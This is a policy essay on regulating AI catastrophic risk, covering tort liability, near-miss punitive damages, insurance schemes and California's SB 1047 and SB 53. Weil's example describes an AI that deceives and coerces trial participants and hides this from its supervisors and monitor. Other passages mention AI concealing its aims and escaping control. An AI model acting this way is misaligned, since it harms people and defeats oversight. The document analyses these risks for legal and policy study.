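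### Adding one reason to another

Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that AI's costs and benefits are uncertain, and they argue that taking both kinds of harm seriously can resolve doubts about whether to regulate. In effect, they add the two reasons together, which is sound when a single duty reduces both harms. Suppose a licensing scheme costs €100 million a year, prevents €70 million of ordinary harm, and prevents catastrophic losses that officials value, very roughly, at €50 million. The combined benefit of €120 million exceeds the cost, although neither benefit would do so alone.

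The total is misleading if the scheme has separable parts. Suppose bias tests cost €20 million and produce all €70 million of the ordinary benefit, while biological tests cost €80 million and produce the €50 million benefit from reducing catastrophic risk. The scheme's total benefits still exceed its total costs, but the legislature could raise the net benefit by €30 million by dropping the biological tests. Anyone who wants to keep them has to justify them by catastrophic risk alone, for example by arguing that officials should give extra weight to the worst outcome.

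The claim that some risks are inherent in the technology has a similar weakness. Arbel and colleagues argue that sorting people by historical data inherently leads to discrimination, and that highly capable autonomous systems would be dangerous because they are powerful and hard to predict. These are different features of AI, and a system can have one without the other. A program that ranks CVs, for example, need not be autonomous. Both features are reasons to intervene before a system is in use, but they often occur in different systems. The claim is strongest for general-purpose models, because the same model can discriminate in one product and help an attacker through another.

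### How rules for immediate harms miss rare ones

Kolt thinks that laws designed around immediate harms can leave the largest ones uncovered. He borrows the term *black swan* from the writer Nassim Taleb, who used it for an event that is hard to predict, has extreme effects and seems easy to explain afterwards. Kolt reviewed American and European proposals up to 2023 and found that they did too little about three dangers:

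- faults in general-purpose models, which can spread to every product built on them;
- the spread of models to people who adapt them for crime or attacks;
- gradual damage to social and political institutions.

The last of these makes Kolt's category wider than catastrophic risk in the sense of a single disastrous event.

Part of the problem was that drafters defined harm narrowly. A Canadian bill counted only physical or psychological harm, property damage, and economic loss suffered by an individual. A video recommendation system could decide a close election by changing one vote in 200, yet none of the voters it swayed would have suffered any of these harms.

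The draft EU AI Act would have exempted providers of general-purpose systems from the duties for high-risk uses if their instructions ruled out those uses. Such instructions may protect an honest customer, but a terrorist will ignore them. The final Act's duties on systemic risk answer part of Kolt's criticism. Legislators had to add these duties because the rules on hiring and credit would never have covered the risk from pathogens.

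Kolt also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a new technology is easiest to change before anyone can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A government that waits for ordinary harms before deciding where it needs rules may therefore act too late.

### Kolt's five principles

Kolt's remedy is "algorithmic preparedness", which means designing laws for rare, large harms from the beginning. He proposes five principles:

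1. *Anticipation.* Regulators should try to prevent large-scale harm in advance, since no payment could make up for some losses. To stay informed, they could test advanced models, make developers report the results of audits, or protect and reward employees who disclose dangers.
2. *Diversification.* Governments should combine measures that are unlikely to fail together. They could regulate chip makers and cloud companies as well as developers, and use more than one regulator.
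3. *Scalability.* A measure should keep working as AI systems become more numerous and complex. Requiring people to oversee fast, widely used systems would become too expensive, so Kolt wants regulators to invest in automated auditing.
4. *Experimentation.* Regulators should keep trying new methods, measure the results and abandon what does not work.
5. *Recalibrating risk.* When officials compare costs and benefits, they should give more weight to worst-case outcomes.

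Diversification works only if the measures fail independently. Suppose a filter misses 10% of dangerous requests and a monitoring system also misses 10%. If their failures are independent, only 1% of dangerous requests get past both. But if both use the same model to recognise danger, they may miss the same requests, in which case the second adds almost nothing. A single licensing office has the same weakness, because one mistaken approval lets a dangerous model through. Arbel and colleagues also want a variety of measures for this reason.

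Kolt illustrates experimentation with a hypothetical government program that pays the public to find faults in high-risk systems. Officials would offer different rewards to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' findings with existing incident reports. They would then plant faults in some systems and see whether anyone noticed. This would let regulators measure the program's success rate without waiting for a disaster, though officials can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

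Kolt acknowledges that his principles would be expensive to follow and that even a varied set of measures may fail. His disagreement with Arbel and colleagues is fairly narrow, because they too want explicit rules for the most likely routes to catastrophe, such as systems that modify their own code. They differ more over laws that address only present harms. Arbel and colleagues see such laws as a first step, but Kolt worries that the laws make untested methods permanent and provide no way to replace them.

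### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Arbel and colleagues also expect concern about present harms and concern about catastrophe to reinforce each other politically. Fear of catastrophe can bring attention and money to AI regulation, and it may win over people who would not normally campaign against bias. They compare this to climate change, citing a study in which people who had noticed its immediate effects were more likely to have changed their minds about climate change as a whole. But extreme weather and long-term warming are parts of one process, whereas biased hiring and an engineered epidemic have mostly separate causes.

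Critics expect the opposite effect. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), an article on public debate about catastrophic risks, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this worry in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to human existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes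 or, in the later experiments, how likely and significant those outcomes were.

The table gives the main effects of reading the existential headlines. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few results below 0.05 would appear by chance, so they also reported P values adjusted for the number of tests.

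| What participants rated | Experiment | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | 0.00 |
| | Third | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | 0.00 |
| | Third | +0.12 on a 5-point scale | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | +0.36 on a 10-point scale | 0.37 |
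| | Third | +0.07 on a 10-point scale | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 on a 10-point scale | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of existential harm, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm. One result did fit the critics' worry. In the second experiment, the perceived impact of immediate harm fell by 0.42, and the adjusted P value just missed the usual threshold. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. This is evidence against a large fall but not against a small one. The experiments also give little support to Arbel and colleagues, because the increase in concern about immediate harm in the first experiment was weaker in the third.

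The experiments also could not show how people divide scarce resources. Participants could rate every harm highly, but a minister with time for one bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose. The British government made such a choice when it dropped bias from its AI institute's focus, and such decisions do not depend on how individuals react to headlines. Hoes was suitably cautious in a University of Zurich announcement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

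### One rule, different reasons

Members of a coalition can agree on a rule without settling which harm matters more. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, called this an *incompletely theorised agreement*. For example, three people might support the same law protecting endangered species, one out of a sense of duty to nature, another because species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

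Sunstein described how people who disagree about abstract principles can still agree on a particular case. He contrasted this with the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who was more interested in how people who disagree about particular questions could agree on abstract principles. Sunstein thought his approach suited judges especially, because they have many cases to decide, little time, and colleagues they must keep working with.

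In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI researchers who worry about near-term harms and those who worry about long-term ones. They recommend it when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. Both groups might, for instance, support limits on technology that covertly shapes people's behaviour, the first because it worries about companies that profit from surveillance and the second because it worries that one generation could fix its values permanently.

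Stix and Maas also argue that experts have more influence when they appear united. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-missile systems agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. A public quarrel among nanotechnologists in 2003 may have deprived their field of a chance at similar influence. These cases were picked to illustrate the argument, so they are weak evidence for it, but the treaty suggests that a specific goal helps.

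Stix and Maas see three dangers in such agreements. An agreement may collapse when AI changes, because nobody worked out its limits. Settling early may prevent the two groups from discovering a policy that both would have preferred. The groups may also agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which leaves the disagreement in place and changes nothing. They therefore want agreements on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

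### Where the agreement breaks down

Suppose a civil rights group and a biosecurity group both support a law that requires developers to test AI models before release. The legislature passes it with that general wording and leaves the details to an agency. Sunstein observed that legislators have often created agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety" and leaving others to decide what that means. A judge can decide one case without settling the underlying theory, but the agency has to keep making choices on which the two groups disagree.

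The scope of the law is the first of these choices. The civil rights group wants it to cover every tool that ranks job applicants, including cheap ones. The biosecurity group cares about a few of the most capable models and wants developers to test them before using them internally. If the agency sets a high threshold for training computation, it will satisfy the biosecurity group and exempt most hiring tools.

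Work on present harms and work on catastrophic ones also compete for the agency's budget, which could pay for statisticians who analyse selection rates or biologists who know which laboratory steps are difficult. If ministers judge the agency by the number of complaints it resolves, it will probably hire the statisticians, because people don't file complaints about epidemics that haven't happened.

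When a model fails its test, the groups want different responses. A hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.75 might reasonably stay on sale for six months while its developer improves it, but six months would be far too long for a model that could guide an amateur through making a virus. The civil rights group also wants the agency to publish the results, since New York's law relies on applicants being able to read them. But an attacker could learn what to ask from a detailed account of how a model failed a biology test. Arbel and colleagues themselves want courts to be very cautious about including certain test results and model outputs in public filings.

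If a developer sues, the *Chenery* rule limits the agency to defending a requirement with the reasons it gave when it adopted it. An agency that had justified testing only as a way to reduce discrimination could not defend biological tests by citing the risk of an epidemic. It could give both reasons from the start, but it would need evidence for each and a statute that covers both.

Courts usually give Congress more freedom over its reasons than they give agencies, so the agreement would be safer if Congress itself specified the tests, the models they cover and the consequences of failure. But the coalition would then have to agree before the vote on the questions it had left to the agency.

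## Can liability for small harms account for catastrophic risk?

*Tort law*, which lets people claim compensation for injuries, already obliges everyone to take reasonable care not to harm others, so an injured person can sue an AI developer even where no legislature has passed a law on AI. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, and no official has to tell it how. A coalition that cannot agree on a testing law might therefore hope that lawsuits will make developers more careful. This incentive is weak for a catastrophe, however, because nobody could collect most of the compensation owed.

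### Why ordinary damages do not deter a catastrophe

Courts normally award *compensatory damages*, which cover what the victim lost. If a company pays for all the harm it causes, it gains by spending a dollar on safety whenever that prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. But liability gives it no incentive to prevent harm beyond what it and its insurers can pay. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the full damages *judgment-proof*. A developer that goes bankrupt after causing 10,000 deaths would lose no more if it caused a million. After a severe enough disaster, there might be no working court, or no survivors to sue.

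In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the law professor estimated that current insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess regulations, so a $10 billion policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses $20 billion as an amount that insurers could feasibly cover, wholly or mostly.

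Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
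| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society because its cost and expected harm total $400 million, compared with more than $2 billion for the basic one. But the developer's own total is $60 million with the basic programme and $205 million with the comprehensive one, so it has a financial reason to choose the basic one.

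That calculation assumes *strict liability*, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. Ramakrishnan prefers *negligence*, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, because extra precautions might then save a developer from bankruptcy. His figures only partly support this, because escaping liability is worth at most $50 million to this developer (1% of $5 billion), and no rule that collects money only after the catastrophe can give it a larger incentive. That amount would justify spending another $40 million on the advanced programme, if a jury would accept it as reasonable care, but not another $190 million on the comprehensive one.

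### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes collecting the money earlier through *punitive damages*, which courts sometimes award on top of compensation. Juries would award them in near misses, where the developer can pay for the harm done but an uninsurable catastrophe could easily have happened instead. The punitive damages would reflect that potential catastrophe.

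In his example, a company tells an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. It hides this from its human supervisors and from a less capable but more trusted AI system that monitors it. The participants fall seriously ill and sue. This system's misconduct came to light while it was pursuing a narrow goal. A system with larger ambitions might have behaved well until it could do far more damage, and the people who deployed this one probably could not have been sure which kind they had.

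Suppose 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

- Compensation: 100 × $100,000 = $10 million
- Expected harm from the catastrophe: 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion
- Punitive damages for each participant: $2 billion ÷ 100 = $20 million

Each participant receives punitive damages of 200 times their compensation. The injuries alone could not justify that amount. They provide a plaintiff and some evidence about the system, but the reason for the $2 billion is the risk of catastrophe, which the participants' lawyers would have to prove separately.

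### When a dangerous system injures nobody

A $2 billion award makes the developer bear the full risk only if deploying the system was certain to lead to such a lawsuit. If a risk like this produces a compensable case only one time in ten, the developer expects to pay $200 million, although it still exposes the public to $2 billion of expected harm.

Weil's full formula can correct this. The punitive damages for one plaintiff, S, are

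S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm too large to compensate, here $2 billion. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own compensation, $100,000. C<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm the developer should have *expected*. The developer had a one-in-ten chance of causing $10 million of such harm, so C<sub>T</sub> is $1 million. If the last fraction is 1, each participant receives $2 billion × 0.1 = $200 million. The whole award is $20 billion, and a one-in-ten chance of paying it costs the developer $2 billion on average, which equals N.

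The correction depends on how the court estimates C<sub>T</sub>. Weil has suggested this would be fairly easy, because the company would withdraw the system after the failure and the court could add up the harm it had done. In the example, that method puts C<sub>T</sub> at $10 million instead of $1 million, so each participant gets $20 million again and the tenfold shortfall returns. A jury would have to estimate the chance of a near miss as well as the chance of a catastrophe.

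The last fraction concerns *elasticity*, which measures how far precautions against a plaintiff's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk:

elasticity = percentage fall in catastrophic risk ÷ percentage fall in the plaintiff's expected harm

The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. E<sub>P</sub> is the elasticity for this plaintiff's injury, and E<sub>A</sub> is the average for all the compensable harms the system might cause.

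For example, suppose the trial system might also injure people by miscalculating doses, and that deceit and miscalculation each account for half of the expected compensable harm. Precautions against deceit have an elasticity of 0.8 and precautions against miscalculation 0.2, so the average is 0.5. A deceived participant would receive 1.6 times the $200 million, or $320 million, and a participant who got the wrong dose would receive 0.4 times, or $80 million. The developer's expected payment is still $2 billion, but more of it goes to the cases that reveal more about the larger danger.

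A $20 billion award may be more than the developer can pay. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), Weil explains that the general limit depends on the number of near misses per catastrophe. If there are 1,000, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe up to 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss, but if there are only ten, the limit is ten times that loss. In the example, a 10% chance of a near miss and a 0.2% chance of catastrophe give a ratio of 50 to one. With $10 billion of insurance, the scheme could therefore account for a catastrophe of up to $500 billion, half the size of the example's.

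### Legal limits on punitive damages

Under existing American law, a jury can award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Weil concedes that plaintiffs could rarely prove this about an AI developer. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer would risk punitive damages if it released a dangerous model and then claimed that it had been unable to reduce the danger. This argument would cover a company that ignored alarming results from its own tests, but not one that sincerely and reasonably thought its model was safe.

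The US Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected an award of 145 times the compensation and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Weil's example has a ratio of 200, which rises to 2,000 after correcting for the nine times in ten when nobody sues.

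Weil replies that the main purpose of punitive damages is to deter conduct that compensation alone would deter too little, and that this purpose does not depend on malice. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in the 1990s that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. Courts did not follow them, and Weil told AXRP he does not expect courts to follow him either. A state legislature could remove the malice requirement by statute. Weil thinks a statute would also warn companies in advance, which might meet part of the due-process objection, but a statute could not overrule the Supreme Court on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.

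### Can a jury estimate a 0.2% risk?

If the jury puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award in the simple example falls from $2 billion to $200 million. Each side would bring experts, and experts disagree enormously about catastrophic AI risk. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects courts' estimates to be improvised, vary widely and leave out much of the available information.

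Weil has two answers. First, any safety rule rests on an estimate of the risk, even an unstated one. Regulators have to make theirs before anything has failed, and they also have to work out which precautions would help. Second, juries' estimates don't need to be accurate as long as they are not biased in one direction, because a developer deciding whether to release a model responds to what it expects to pay on average.

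The first answer is sound, but the second requires juries to make a difficult estimate. Their errors would average out over many cases, but a developer might face only one. The jurors would also have just heard from people whom the system deceived and injured, which could make a worse outcome seem more likely than it was. Weil wants them to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at the time of deployment. He suggests that experts test the system for particular routes to catastrophe and multiply two probabilities for each route. If there is a 4% chance that the system is capable of following a route and a 5% chance that it would do so if it could, the risk from that route is 0.2%. The sum over the tested routes is a minimum, since it omits those that nobody has thought of.

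### Suppressed warnings and catastrophes without warning

A developer might also try to prevent near misses without reducing the larger danger. Suppose it trains the clinical trial system to avoid the kinds of deceit that participants notice. The chance of a lawsuit falls from 10% to 5%, but the chance of catastrophe stays at 0.2%. With a fixed award of $2 billion, the developer's expected payment would halve to $100 million. Weil's formula removes this saving. C<sub>T</sub> falls to $500,000, the total award doubles to $40 billion, and the expected payment remains $2 billion.

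The formula stops working once near misses become rare enough. If the chance of one fell to 1%, the award would have to be $200 billion, which would probably bankrupt the developer. If the developer eliminated near misses, it would pay nothing. Weil acknowledges that the formula can fail this way but sees no strong reason to think it likely, though there is little evidence either way.

Companies may also avoid learning about a danger. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns that fear of lawsuits could discourage developers from investigating and documenting risks, because plaintiffs could use the records to prove negligence. Weil's proposal could strengthen this motive, since a developer's own test showing a 0.2% risk might be worth $2 billion to the plaintiffs. A jury could still ask what the developer *should* have known, but it would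 have less evidence.

In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan adds that liability can favour the riskier way of releasing a model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can log what customers do with it. If it publishes the weights instead, the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove that the attackers used that model. Strict liability would not remove this advantage, but under negligence the company would at least have to weigh it against the chance that a jury would consider the release careless.

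Some catastrophes may not be preceded by smaller incidents. A system might conceal its aims until it could achieve them, or a terrorist group might succeed at its first attempt. A near miss also leads to liability only if someone suffers an injury they can sue over. A failed attempt to make a biological weapon might hurt nobody, and the break-in at Hugging Face, although arguably a near miss, did modest damage to one company and its users. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that his method would not work for risks that are unlikely to produce warnings. For those, he would consider requiring developers to get official approval before release, as drug companies must.

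### Should lawsuits or regulation come first?

van der Merwe and colleagues think that tort law should fill the gap until governments regulate the most capable models, and supplement regulation after that. Their main reason is that a company has no financial incentive to avoid harm beyond what it can pay. They also doubt that lawsuits can keep up with AI, since a case can take years and most end in a settlement that sets no precedent.

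They also worry about a "winner's curse", in which the companies that release models most eagerly may be those that most underestimate the danger. Someone who thinks a disaster is impossible will not fear having to pay for it. A regulator can require precautions from every company, whatever its managers believe.

Weil replies that regulators know less about frontier models than the companies do, and that they can require established precautions but cannot easily make anyone look for new ones. Finding new precautions is especially valuable because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe. If a developer must pay for harm even when it has followed every known precaution, it has a reason to fund that search. Weil would have the legislature set the liability rules in advance, which would deal with the slowness of courts.

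For overconfident companies, he proposes compulsory liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Before releasing the model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough capital. He admits that this is partly regulation.

The admission narrows the disagreement considerably. To set the amount of insurance, an official would have to estimate before a model's release the worst harm it could do, the kind of judgement Weil doubts regulators can make well. Compulsory insurance would restrain a reckless company, but it would not solve the problem of harms too large for the company to pay for, because insurers also limit what they will pay. van der Merwe and colleagues suspect that some of these risks may be uninsurable.

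Ramakrishnan now goes further, concluding that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to ensure that developers investigate their models properly. The point is strong even if one accepts Weil's plan, because near-miss damages depend on evidence that developers would have a financial reason not to produce, and a legal duty to test would supply that evidence.

### The state as insurer

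Trout doubts that any scheme based on lawsuits would change behaviour much. Weil's use of punitive damages has no precedent and would require a major change throughout tort law. Near misses that are reliably related to catastrophe may be hard to find. Trout also argues that the link between a precaution today and a possible award years later is so loose that a company might prefer to invest in good lawyers instead.

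Trout proposes that the government insure developers against disasters. Anyone training a model above a threshold of computing power would pay a fee before each training run, based on its risk. For a system with a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, a fair fee would be about $2 billion. The state could collect it without waiting for a near miss, and the developer would avoid a one-in-ten chance of a $20 billion judgment. The insurance would be worthless after human extinction, as Trout recognises, but the fee would still discourage the risk, as a tax on pollution does.

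Nuclear power provides a precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American plant operators to buy insurance, limits their liability and provides for government cover. Trout objects that the government set its fees by multiplying a plant's maximum output by a fixed number, so an operator could not lower them by running the plant more safely. Weil rejects the limit on liability because he wants AI developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves.

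To set the AI fees, a government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each one was. Trout proposes paying the experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. If 40% of experts say the chance of a disaster exceeds 1%, but the experts predicted on average that only 25% would say so, that answer scores well. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly, provided most of the others do too. To stop developers from understating their own risk, the agency could ignore each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

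The survey would reward experts for answering candidly, but it could not correct a mistake that most of them shared. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. He also recommends tying the fee to the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. To the extent that the fee depended on computing power alone, a careful developer and a careless one who used the same amount would pay the same, which is the fault he finds in the nuclear fees.

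Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research. Developers would contribute to projects they found useful, and the government would match their contributions more generously when more developers contributed. Under the standard matching formula, a project would receive $16 million in total if four developers gave $1 million each, but the government would add nothing if a single developer gave $4 million. Matching would help because a safety discovery benefits every developer even though only one has to pay for it, a problem that liability leaves largely unsolved.

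### Courts, legislatures and insurers in 2025 and 2026

The recent American lawsuits concern injuries to individual people. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that Character.ai's chatbot was a "product" in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. The ruling matters because plaintiffs can sometimes win a product liability case without proving negligence. But Ramakrishnan points out that this branch of law covers only products that a company sells or distributes, so it would not apply if thieves stole a model's weights from the developer and used them in an attack.

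In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company cut months of planned safety testing to one week to release a model a day before Google released a rival. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable precautions. Later that year, other families brought similar claims over suicides and a homicide. Any damages would reflect those deaths and the company's conduct towards those users. Still, a ruling on whether a developer may shorten its tests to beat a competitor would be useful to plaintiffs in a near-miss case.

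According to Ramakrishnan, American legislatures have begun to change the liability rules for AI developers, mostly to address harms such as these suicides. California and New York have separately required frontier developers to disclose their precautions against catastrophic misuse. These disclosure laws could affect lawsuits indirectly, because courts often treat violating a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence.

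The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability. Another directive, which EU member states had until December 2026 to put into national law, makes clear that strict product liability covers software, including AI. It compensates for damage that has occurred, so it does not allow Weil's charge for damage that might have occurred.

Some insurers have tried to limit their exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) suggests covering larger losses in layers, as nuclear insurance does, with private insurers paying first, then a national fund, and governments acting together to guarantee the rest. It also reports that few scholars want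 the state to bear the whole cost, except where the government is closely involved in the risky activity.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a mutual insurer that frontier companies would own and use to insure one another. It also considers catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster happens. These would draw on financial markets, which hold far more money than insurers do. The paper's third option is to limit or forbid punitive damages. This would make an insurer's losses easier to predict, but it would remove the charge for near misses that Weil's proposal depends on.

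## How do laws aimed at catastrophic risk state their grounds?

Damages and insurance cover only what somebody can pay, so a government that wants precautions against larger losses has to require them in advance. California's legislature tried to do this for AI in August 2024 by passing SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. A year later the legislature passed a milder successor, SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed with close copies. All of these bills expressly aim to prevent catastrophe, rather than treating that as a side benefit of fighting fraud or discrimination. This avoids the doubts about legal reach that the FTC faces, but the legislatures then have to explain why they are acting against something that has not happened.

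American legislatures often explain their reasons for a law in *findings*, a list of statements at the start of the statute. Findings impose no duties, but they can help a court interpret an unclear clause or, when a law restricts speech, identify the legislature's actual purpose.

### SB 1047 and its single finding on danger

Only the third of the four findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) describes a danger. It says that future AI, if humans do not properly control it, might help people create weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons. The first two praise the state's AI industry and the technology's benefits, and the last says that the state should help avoid the most severe risks.

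The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
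- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The drafters did not say how many deaths make "mass casualties", and the last item left the list open.

The bill would have imposed heavy duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and of some expensive adaptations of those models. Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing the model or using it commercially, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and could not have gone ahead if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill would also have required an outside audit every year from 2026. If a violation caused injury or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing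 used in training ($10 million for a $100 million model), and 30% for later violations.

The findings give little support to some of these duties. For example, a duty to be able to shut a model down protects mainly against loss of control, but the third finding is about weapons that people might make and mentions control only in its opening words.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to its design but not to acting early. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

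Newsom objected that SB 1047 selected models by size. A small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, or more so, and he thought a law that covered only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill didn't consider whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. Finally, he wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

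The objection about small models was sound, but the objection about use fits ordinary harms better than catastrophic ones. If a bank lets software decide who gets a loan, a regulator can supervise the bank. But someone who wants help with a pathogen doesn't need a model deployed in a high-risk environment. They can use the same chatbot a student uses for homework, if it is capable enough and doesn't refuse.

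### How SB 53 answered the veto

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models. A newsletter article calls the bill that followed, SB-53, a "weaker sequel" and describes it as an attempt to turn the group's recommendations into law (*California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*).

Newsom signed California's frontier AI model disclosure law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

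The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has sixteen findings. One lists misuse and malfunction separately and gives AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Another cites the experts' report and testimony at legislative hearings. Several concern a lack of information, and state that the main developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily but that some of what developers report is too inconsistent or incomplete to protect the public.

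The duties match those findings fairly well, because most of them produce information. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing these risks who disclose a serious danger.

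SB 53 has no equivalent of the ban on releasing a dangerous model, and it does not require an outside audit. According to a California Assembly analysis from July 2025, the bill, unlike SB 1047, also did not require developers to be able to shut a model down. A later Assembly analysis lists further cuts, including a reduction in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

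The legislature therefore met Newsom's demand for evidence by citing some and making developers supply more. It did much less about his other objections. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and takes no account of how people use a model. In one finding, the legislature concedes that smaller models may become dangerous and that California may then need another law. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but the criteria mostly concern whether a threshold is simple, predictable and easy for outsiders to verify. SB 1047, by contrast, required its agency to choose thresholds that captured models with a significant risk of critical harm. SB 53 is arguably further than SB 1047 from what Newsom asked for on this point, where he was most clearly right.

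The biggest change from SB 1047 to SB 53 was the burden on a developer whose harmless model is caught by the threshold. SB 53 requires some paperwork, while SB 1047 could have required an audit and a shutdown system and led to a dispute over whether the release was lawful.

### Would a large enough fraud count as a catastrophe?

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escapes the control of its developer or user; or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

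Under the statute, theft includes "theft by false pretense", which is a form of fraud. A fraud can therefore qualify, but only if it is enormous and no human meaningfully supervises it. If an AI agent obtained $1.2 billion by sending a bank false payment instructions while nobody was watching it, that would meet the definition. It would not if a criminal read and approved each message. A theft of $400 million that caused the bank's shares to lose $3 billion in value would not qualify either, because the Act excludes losses in the value of equity.

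A harder case is an unsupervised agent that telephones 1.2 million people and takes $1,000 from each. The total is the same $1.2 billion, but a court would have to decide whether the calls were one incident or many, because the Act does not define "incident". Either way, ordinary voice-cloning scams fall far outside the law, which covers fraud only as one way of causing a very large loss.

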